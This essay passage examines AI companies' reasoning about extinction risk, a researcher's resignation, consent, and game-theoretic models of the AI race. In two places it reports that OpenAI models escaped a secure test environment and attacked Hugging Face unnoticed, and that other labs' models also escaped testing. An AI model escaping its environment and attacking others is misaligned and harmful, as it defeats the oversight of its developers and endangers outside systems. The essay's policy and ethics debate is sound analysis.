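Marks's remark about senior staff is one person's impression, without figures, but other people at Anthropic described something similar. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In an internal chat seen by The New York Times, one employee said that staff had all been saying this already and Coxon had merely made it public, according to *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026). Coxon said in the post that Axios quotes that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible and express more fear in private.

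Neither company had commented when Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared. An Anthropic spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and that it was the first lab to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The reply, as reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, did not dispute anything Hubinger or Marks had written.

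OpenAI's actions also seemed to conflict with its warnings. Days before Coxon's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of racing ahead whatever the cost "seems absurd" to anyone who has really taken in how much is at stake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. Pachocki did say he wanted labs to slow down voluntarily and governments to pass binding rules.

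Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight and soon passed 150 million views. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". David Sacks wanted Anthropic's share offering paused until someone had investigated the claims. Lichtenberg attributes the reaction largely to timing, since American opinion had turned against data centres that spring, and he warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible.

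Some critics also complained that Coxon had exposed nothing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, names and particular projects that regulators could stop, and she quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle on either company. That criticism is fair and would matter a great deal in court. But the charge of recklessness requires only that the builders expect a serious chance of catastrophe and are still building, and Anthropic's own staff had confirmed both.

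### One in ten, by other industries' standards

Axios pointed out that week that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10,000 times higher over a period one-fifth as long, and a bridge collapse kills only the people on or near the bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares write that governments would immediately close a bridge if engineers forecast a 10 to 25% chance that it would kill even one person.

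Anthropic can't easily reject this kind of comparison, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes it himself. He wrote in June 2026 that frontier models should be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and drugs are. If a model fails, he wants the government to have its release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

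One reply is that a bridge engineer's estimate comes from measurement and long experience, while a p(doom) is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares agree but think this makes matters worse, because in any mature field, an engineer who could only guess whether a structure would stand would not be allowed to build it.

A better reply is that regulators approve particular products, and Hubinger's 10% is about future models, not current products. A company can design a dangerous aircraft without breaking any rule, so long as it doesn't fly passengers in it. By that analogy, Anthropic would have to justify itself only when it tried to release the dangerous model.

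But it may be impossible to keep a dangerous AI system from putting people at risk before its release. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) points out that a company has to run a model to test it, so the testers are exposed before anyone knows what the model can do. A year later, in the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and their developers didn't notice. Models at Anthropic and Meta also got out of their test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). No one died in these incidents, but they weaken the idea that the public is safe until a model is released.

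Some people would accept a higher risk than a bridge engineer would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other disasters. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every new release carried a 2% risk, the chance that humanity survived them all would fall below half after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). Häggström expects some readers to find even Aaronson's limit shocking, but Hubinger's estimate is at least five times as high.

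The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a famous precedent for this kind of gamble. Before the test, Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, although their report called further work on the subject "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in 2023 while writing that it needed further research to characterise some of the risks. The precedent is less useful as a defence of AI development, however, because many of the people building AI do not believe the probability of catastrophe is tiny.

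### Nobody asked the passengers

Häggström asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case nobody knows the probability, the stakes are far larger, and the people at risk were not asked. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver. The comparison is weakest on benefits, since AI offers far more than five minutes, as he acknowledges. But a large benefit doesn't normally entitle a driver to decide for his passengers. Doctors do give very dangerous treatments to people who would otherwise die, but with the patient's agreement.

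The medical rule can't simply be extended to everyone on Earth. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that if every affected person has a veto, no large engineering project can ever go ahead, but if people lack a veto, they haven't given informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for a weaker, democratic form of consent, given through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like that. The American midterms of November 2026 came a little closer, since AI was a central issue, but much of the interest was in power bills and jobs. Most of the people at risk also cannot vote in American elections.

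This part of the case against the companies seems the most robust because it does not depend on the exact odds. A private firm has no more right to impose a 1% chance of extinction on strangers than a 10% chance. Coxon made the same point when he said that companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems, and Fortune has reported that Amodei is deeply uncomfortable with AI companies regulating themselves. But power stations and airlines also impose risks on people who never individually agreed to them, within limits that legislatures and regulators set. Where no such limits exist for AI, governments are partly at fault, and a company that asks for limits is less to blame than one that lobbies against them.

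### Contradiction, irrationality and wrongdoing

Critics who call AI developers inconsistent can mean different things. Suppose a ferry owner says there is a one-in-ten chance that his boat will sink this year.

He might give that number whenever anyone asks but still send his children across every weekend because he ordinarily assumes the boat is sound. He then holds contradictory beliefs. Or he might believe the number consistently, care about his children more than anything, and still put them on the boat when he could send them by road. His beliefs are then consistent, but he acts on them irrationally. Or he might never board the ferry himself and get rich selling tickets to people who have no other way across. That man has consistent beliefs and acts on them efficiently, but he is the worst of the three. In terms of the rule that a precaution is worth taking if p × L × r > C, the man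 who contradicts himself uses two values of p, the irrational man refuses a precaution that his own values favour, and the wrongdoer leaves the passengers out of L.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly accuse the lab heads of contradiction. They write that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect can differ, and they suspect that many executives understand the argument for extinction without feeling it. Their example is Altman's 2015 joke about great companies before the end of the world. They take its lack of grief or horror, which the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", as a sign of this, but say that they are guessing. Coxon's complaint that OpenAI's staff haven't internalised the stakes is similar, as is Pachocki's remark, although he was describing people in general.

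They also accuse Amodei of something closer to irrationality, because his 2023 answer stressed the 75 to 90% chance that everything would be fine. They call this scope neglect, a failure to become more concerned as the number of lives at stake grows. It's a reasonable criticism of his answer but a poor basis for judging his decisions, because he could sound too cheerful in an interview and still weigh the risk properly at work.

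Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone is "morally impermissible". He considers whether the developers' leaders might be unaware of the danger, but rejects this because they have talked about it so often. His accusation is moral, so he doesn't need to show that anyone is confused. He allows that developers have reasons, including the belief that a rival would build the same thing anyway, but says these reasons explain their conduct without excusing it.

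A critic can make the moral accusation without believing in the danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. He is angry anyway that the companies keep building something they say could kill everyone. His reasoning is sound, because a man who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing there is a one-in-ten chance that it is loaded, has done something terrible even if the gun was empty.

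Newport also thinks there is a real danger, short of extinction, from a narrow class of AI agents that run for days unsupervised, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with essentially no effect on their expected revenue, though he offers no figures. He is less fair when he writes that the Anthropic researchers declared they had no interest in stopping, because in the post he quotes, Marks said that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

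Gary Marcus also doubts the extinction scenario. The Next Web reports that he told Business Insider he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. He has still called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and Newport thinks the boycott is a good start.

The charge of inconsistency fails for a few builders. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that even if AI turned out not to be good for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". People who feel this way can believe the risk is high and build AI without contradicting themselves, so the objection to them is purely moral.

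### How people believe it and carry on

Most builders do not want humanity to end, so their conduct needs another explanation. One is that the people most troubled by the danger don't take these jobs or don't keep them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 over what NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* describes as value conflicts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in 2015 some people thought aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares know several of the founders, but the founders also turned down their advice.

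But Marks says the senior staff who have stayed longest are the most worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if worry alone drove people out. Whether people leave seems to depend more on what they conclude from their worry. Sutskever went on to start another company that aims to build superintelligence. Paul Christiano wrote in the week of Coxon's resignation that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. People stay or join if they think they can reduce the danger from inside, and leave if they don't. We can't tell from publicised resignations how many have done each.

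The evidence for commercial pressure is better, because an insider, Marks, lists commercial incentives among the reasons that developers continue. When he wrote, Anthropic was reportedly preparing for a listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Coxon was two months from receiving his shares and did not wait for them, though many people in his position would have. Outsiders cannot see how much the money matters to any one person, since an employee who stays for the shares behaves just like one who stays out of conviction.

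Motivated reasoning, the tendency to find good arguments for what one already wants to do, is harder to show. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI researchers now often say China will build superintelligence first if they don't, and that OpenAI's founders didn't say this at the start. They take this as a sign that the reason came after the decision. But researchers might also say it now because Chinese companies are much stronger competitors than they were in 2015. Coxon's testimony is more direct. He told Axios that he sometimes sensed an excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helps to justify pressing ahead, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

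The historical examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give do not quite fit the AI executives. The statistician Ronald Fisher smoked, and people used his findings to argue that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead that he insisted was safe. Both men thought there was little danger, which the AI executives don't claim. If the executives are fooling themselves, it is more likely about their own role in the danger. Häggström recounts that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. Each set of founders decided that the technology would be safer in its own hands, so at least some of them must be wrong.

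People also get used to risk. Yudkowsky and Soares point to anaesthetists, whose patients died at a rate of between 1 and 10 in 10,000 for more than two decades. In the 1980s the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut the rate roughly a hundredfold. The scholars they quote think anaesthetists tolerated the old rate because it compared well with the rest of medicine. AI researchers share p(doom) figures in casual conversation, and the former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team put his between 10% and 90%. It is plausible that familiarity has made these numbers less alarming to them, but the only evidence is how they talk.

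Finally, almost everyone at an AI company spends their days on small tasks, such as fixing a piece of training code or running a test, rather than building a whole superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but thinks his own work hardly changes the odds, although they doubt that this explains most people's conduct. Coxon had evidently met this thought, since he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

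Dividing up the work makes each part feel harmless without reducing the total harm. Suppose that 10,000 people build frontier AI and that it has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people. That is 800 million expected deaths, or 80,000 for each builder if they share the responsibility equally. An engineer can answer that someone else would take his place, so his leaving would save nobody. A chief executive could stop his whole company, so he has to argue that another company would take its place.

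## The view that building is consistent because others would build anyway

The leaders of at least three AI companies have argued that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that they can influence only who builds it and how carefully. Someone who accepts this can put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still work at a frontier lab without contradiction. People in the field say the companies are in a race, sustained by "race dynamics", in which each developer or country speeds up because it expects its rivals to.

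### How the builders put it

OpenAI's founders started from this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. Musk gave a similar reason when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build an AI himself.

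Anthropic gives a slightly different argument for its founding. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists largely because its founders think safety researchers must work on frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. Buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it have to build their own.

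In 2023 Anthropic took rapid AI progress as given, but it did not say outright that others would build the technology anyway. It might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but it said it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". In a later text, quoted by a Hacker News commenter called kouteiheika, Anthropic states the premise. It calls its work "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

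The company also admitted that safety work on large models could bring the danger sooner. It said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to release Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, still found the case unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, he objects that the company didn't discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would face, or how its actions would affect other labs. These are serious omissions, because the bet succeeds only if Anthropic stays more careful than its rivals and doesn't push them to move faster.

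In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone was probably bound to find it once the transistor existed. If one company doesn't build it, he writes, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He wants to deny those countries advanced chips for a few years so that the democracies can use the lead to build more carefully.

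The most candid version of this view comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles it trains Claude to follow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to such a disaster, and that no company has an adequate plan to prevent it. He doesn't believe that AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk, and writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that people can easily give bad justifications of this kind, for instance that others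 will build it anyway and they want to be part of the action.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. A frontier company can study frightening behaviour in its own models and tell the public about it, set an example for other companies, and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He believes this outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

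### Why the size of the risk drops out

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that a researcher puts its probability at 25% if she stays out of the industry. She thinks that by joining a careful lab she would cut it to 24%. In expectation, her joining saves

(25% − 24%) × 8 billion = 80 million lives

But she may be wrong about her effect. If her work speeds up the race and raises the risk from 25% to 26%, joining adds 80 million expected deaths. She would give an interviewer the same 25% estimate whether or not she is right about her effect.

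The size of the risk she starts from doesn't matter either. Someone who expects to cut it from 2% to 1%, or from 90% to 89%, also expects to save 80 million lives. So two people can agree about whether to take the job even if one puts p(doom) at 2% and the other at 90%, and two people who both say 25% can disagree about it. In the rule p × L × r > C, the defence concerns only r, the share of the risk that stopping would remove. Its holders think r is about zero, or even negative.

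For a company, the effect on risk has two main parts, which work in opposite directions:

reduction in risk = chance of being first × safety advantage − extra risk from a faster race

Suppose a careful company has a one-in-four chance of being the first to build an AI system that could kill everyone. The risk is 20% if the company builds it first and 25% if anyone else does, so the company's care cuts the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that adds one point of risk, the company still saves 20 million lives in expectation. If the hurry adds one and a half points, the company causes 20 million deaths in expectation. These numbers are only illustrative, but the defence depends on estimates like them, and a half-point change can reverse its conclusion.

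Carlsmith warns that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead, which might be working on safety at a rival lab or advising governments. He doesn't think an employee has to settle whether the company as a whole does good. If a company's existence adds one percentage point of risk, an engineer there who removes a hundredth of a point still saves 800,000 lives in expectation. But he expects that, by default, an employee will strengthen whatever the company is already doing.

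### Two games that give different advice

All this assumes that the rivals will go ahead whatever happens. Game theory can help examine that assumption. Suppose that two labs, A and B, can each race or pause. If one races while the other pauses, the racing lab gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both race, each gets 50. If both pause, each gets 60, because both can develop the technology safely. If either lab races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

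| What happens | A's payoff with no risk | With a 10% risk | With a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B pauses | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Both pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| A pauses, B races | 10 | 9 | 5 |

With a 10% risk, A does better by racing whether B pauses (90 instead of 60) or races (45 instead of 9). B is in the same position, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 45 each, although they would get 60 each if both paused.

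With a 50% risk, A should still race if B races, but if B pauses, A now does better by pausing too (60 instead of 50). This is a stag hunt, named after a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare.

The remedy depends on which game the labs are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would break a promise to pause even if it were certain the other would keep its own, so the promise will not hold without a law or treaty that punishes cheating. In a stag hunt, each lab wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so inspections that let each lab see what the other is doing might be enough.

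People disagree about which game in game theory best describes the AI race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it a classic prisoner's dilemma, and reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the prisoner's dilemma a central tenet of people who want to race, but rejects it because racing isn't in a country's own interest once the dangers are included. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that racing makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that the situation is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). The same labs may also be in different games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races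 for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

In the table's example, the race becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches 40%, because racing alone is then worth no more than pausing together (100 × 0.6 = 60). But this calculation counts a catastrophe only as losing the prize. If a lab head thinks everyone's death would be as bad as winning is good, and so values it at −100, the change comes at 20%. Someone who believes Amodei's 25% estimate and gives everyone's death that value should therefore see the race as a stag hunt.

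If a lab is sure its rival will race, the size of the risk doesn't affect its own choice, because racing and pausing carry the same danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this from a formal model of a race to human-level AI. The result contradicts the common intuition that a big enough disaster must eventually deter the racers. If the rival might pause, the size of the risk matters a great deal.

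### What formal models of the race find

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

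The teams may also dislike each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind which of them wins. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team cuts its precautions until a further cut would add more danger than it is worth in extra chance of winning. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the result is

risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is how much skill matters compared with care. If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues have further formulas for teams that know more. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks:

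| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous, and so does giving them more information. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to. But if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

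This mostly weakens the case for founding new labs, since each one adds a team. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend encouraging teams to merge. But every team in their model has the same goals, so the model can't represent a team that is careful by conviction, as Anthropic says it is. In a closer race, such a team would still have to cut its precautions or accept a smaller chance of winning.

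Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead model two firms that care only about profit, can watch each other, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk generally grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research.

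When the danger is low, both firms race. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, so that what the firms expect of each other decides which of them happens. When the danger is high enough, only restraint is stable. In the simplest case, where the danger is the same however far the leader has gone, restraint pays both firms better than racing once the yearly rate of disaster is above

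growth rate of profits when both race × share of full speed that safety research can't match

If racing makes profits grow at 30% a year and safety research can keep up with development at half of full speed, the threshold is a disaster rate of 15% a year. If racing triples profits every year, the threshold is about 55% a year, which means a 42% chance of disaster in any given year. So profit-seeking firms in a fast-growing industry may race despite risks that almost anyone else would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, as people who warn of extinction say they do.

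Their result is a problem for the race defence. If every lab believed the risk was high, they would probably all hold back, and none would have much reason to expect the others to build anyway. So the defence makes most sense for a developer who thinks the danger is high and that his rivals don't. Some rivals fit that description. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, calls the fears hysterical. But Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis have all warned of the same danger as Amodei, so he can't include them without doubting that they mean it.

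Being behind, as well as being reckless, seems to lead competitors to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices in a two-player game. Unsafe play earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so they do worse than safe players once the risk of ruin passes about 13%. The danger falls only on the player who takes the risk, which gives players more reason for caution than a shared disaster would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise predicts that a country that is ahead will find it easier to pause, and that one that is behind will be tempted to skimp on safety to catch up. The defence that others would build anyway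 is therefore weaker for whichever company is ahead.

The models seem to give conflicting results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because each team in the older model chooses its precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to take fewer. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other, and each can hold back because it would soon see if the other didn't. Inspection therefore helps companies that are trying to slow down together, but it may do harm if they are not.

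### Can every lab be the careful one?

The defence that others would build anyway requires a company only to be more careful than whoever would take its place. Several companies can meet that condition at once if the likely replacement is reckless enough, though at most one can be right in claiming to be the most careful.

Outsiders have trouble telling a careful racer from any other kind. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) that the most safety-minded companies should stay ahead if nobody can arrange a global pause. He proposes that they agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, study alignment on systems just short of superintelligence, and release a safer one at the last possible moment. (SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the opposite view, that careful companies must stop even if the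 race goes on without them.) Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He compares this plan with an openly nationalist post by an American tech entrepreneur and finds that they amount to the same thing in practice. Buterin sees the same reasoning in both, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

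Buterin is right that a safety-focused company and a nationalist racer use the same reasoning, but a company that spends its lead on safety does something the racer doesn't. That lead may be very short, though. The anonymous critic CA23 thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month to spend (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). Amodei has said that an extra year or two would allow researchers to greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, Anthropic's lead would give researchers less than a tenth of that time.

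New entrants have also made the others hurry. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from getting there first, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks. Anthropic at first held its model back. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. According to the post, the company then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. In September 2026, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

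Anthropic replies that it also makes its rivals safer. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as on power. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, says the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. These effects could easily be large enough to matter, but nobody can observe how fast or how carefully Google and OpenAI would have worked without Anthropic.

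### A prediction that can make itself true

In a stag hunt, each lab's choice depends as much on what it expects the other to do as on what it wants. With the 50% risk in the first table, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause too. If each lab thinks the other has an even chance of pausing, both race, and each sees the other's racing as proof that it was right.

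Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay that many people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without trying very hard to do so. She listed technologies that people have held back from despite strong reasons to pursue them, such as human cloning. She also doubted that AI development was an ordinary arms race, since it makes little sense to hurry towards something likely to kill the winner.

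*Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Talk of a race may have the same effect, and some of the people who talk about it stand to benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that allies should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. An official in Beijing who read either text would have more reason to speed up. But China also has its own reasons for wanting powerful AI, so such messages don't explain the whole race.

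The best evidence that the builders have been too pessimistic about their rivals comes from Amodei. In January 2026 he called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He changed his position because he was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, not because he had learned that rivals were willing to slow down. Yet Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for his proposal, which would have been surprising if they had all been determined to build regardless. Their support doesn't prove that they would slow down, since it requires little of them until someone actually does, but it suggests that the leading American companies are closer to a stag hunt than Amodei had assumed.

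Coordinating with China would be harder. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", and he stresses that checking their compliance would be difficult. If China's companies were close behind and its government refused any deal, American companies could slow down together only while their joint lead lasted.

A company could also pause to learn more about whether others would build anyway. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab stop its research into more powerful models, move the staff to safety work and existing products, and start again if nobody follows. The lab would give up part of its lead. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

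### Is someone else's willingness an excuse?

Even if someone else really would build the same thing, some philosophers wouldn't accept that as an excuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do it with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning gives no weight to George's deepest convictions.

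Anthropic's argument resembles the argument for George taking the job, since in both cases someone keener would otherwise do the work, but far more is at stake. The higher stakes make it harder to agree with Williams. George may be entitled to refuse if accepting would save a handful of people, but if it would save 80 million, refusing in order to protect his own integrity starts to look selfish. This holds only if George is right about the effect of taking the job, and people who want a job are bad judges of whether they would do it better than the next person.

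Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argued that each bandit's tiny share of the harm still counts, even if it is too small to notice. By this reasoning, an engineer is not excused just because his own work hardly changes the odds of catastrophe. The engineer would have a stronger excuse if someone else would do exactly the same work in his place, because then his leaving might change nothing.

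Carlsmith also considers the objection that a company should follow whatever policy it would want all the companies to follow. If each lab builds because it expects the others to, they all build, but by that rule they should all stop. He replies that some developers say they will keep building regardless, so Anthropic's choice can't influence theirs. That is a reasonable answer about those developers, but it doesn't cover the companies whose leaders have offered to slow down if others do, which include most of Anthropic's closest rivals.

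In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether it matters that you earn billions along the way. He is confident that people who take on the responsibility of building it have an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that force the choice on them.

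Someone who says he builds only because nobody can stop the others seems to have more reason than anyone to help stop them, since he would then no longer have to build something he considers so dangerous. Carlsmith accepts this. He supports worldwide restraint until people understand much better how to build superintelligence safely, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to take part. A company that does less fits the description in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), which says that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough.

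### What building reveals

If a lab head sincerely believes the defence, his decision to build shows that he thinks the world is a little safer with his company in it. The decision is almost no evidence of whether he puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 60%, because it depends on whether he thinks his company lowers the risk. It is therefore a mistake to infer a low p(doom) from his conduct, or to treat a high p(doom) as evidence that he is careful.

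Nobody has measured how much a single company changes the risk, and the effect may be too small for anyone to estimate. Musk's estimate of the risk itself spans ten points, from 10 to 20%, while a single company probably changes that risk by a few points at most. A forecaster who can't tell 10% from 20% can't detect a change from 24% to 26%. But the case for building depends on whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

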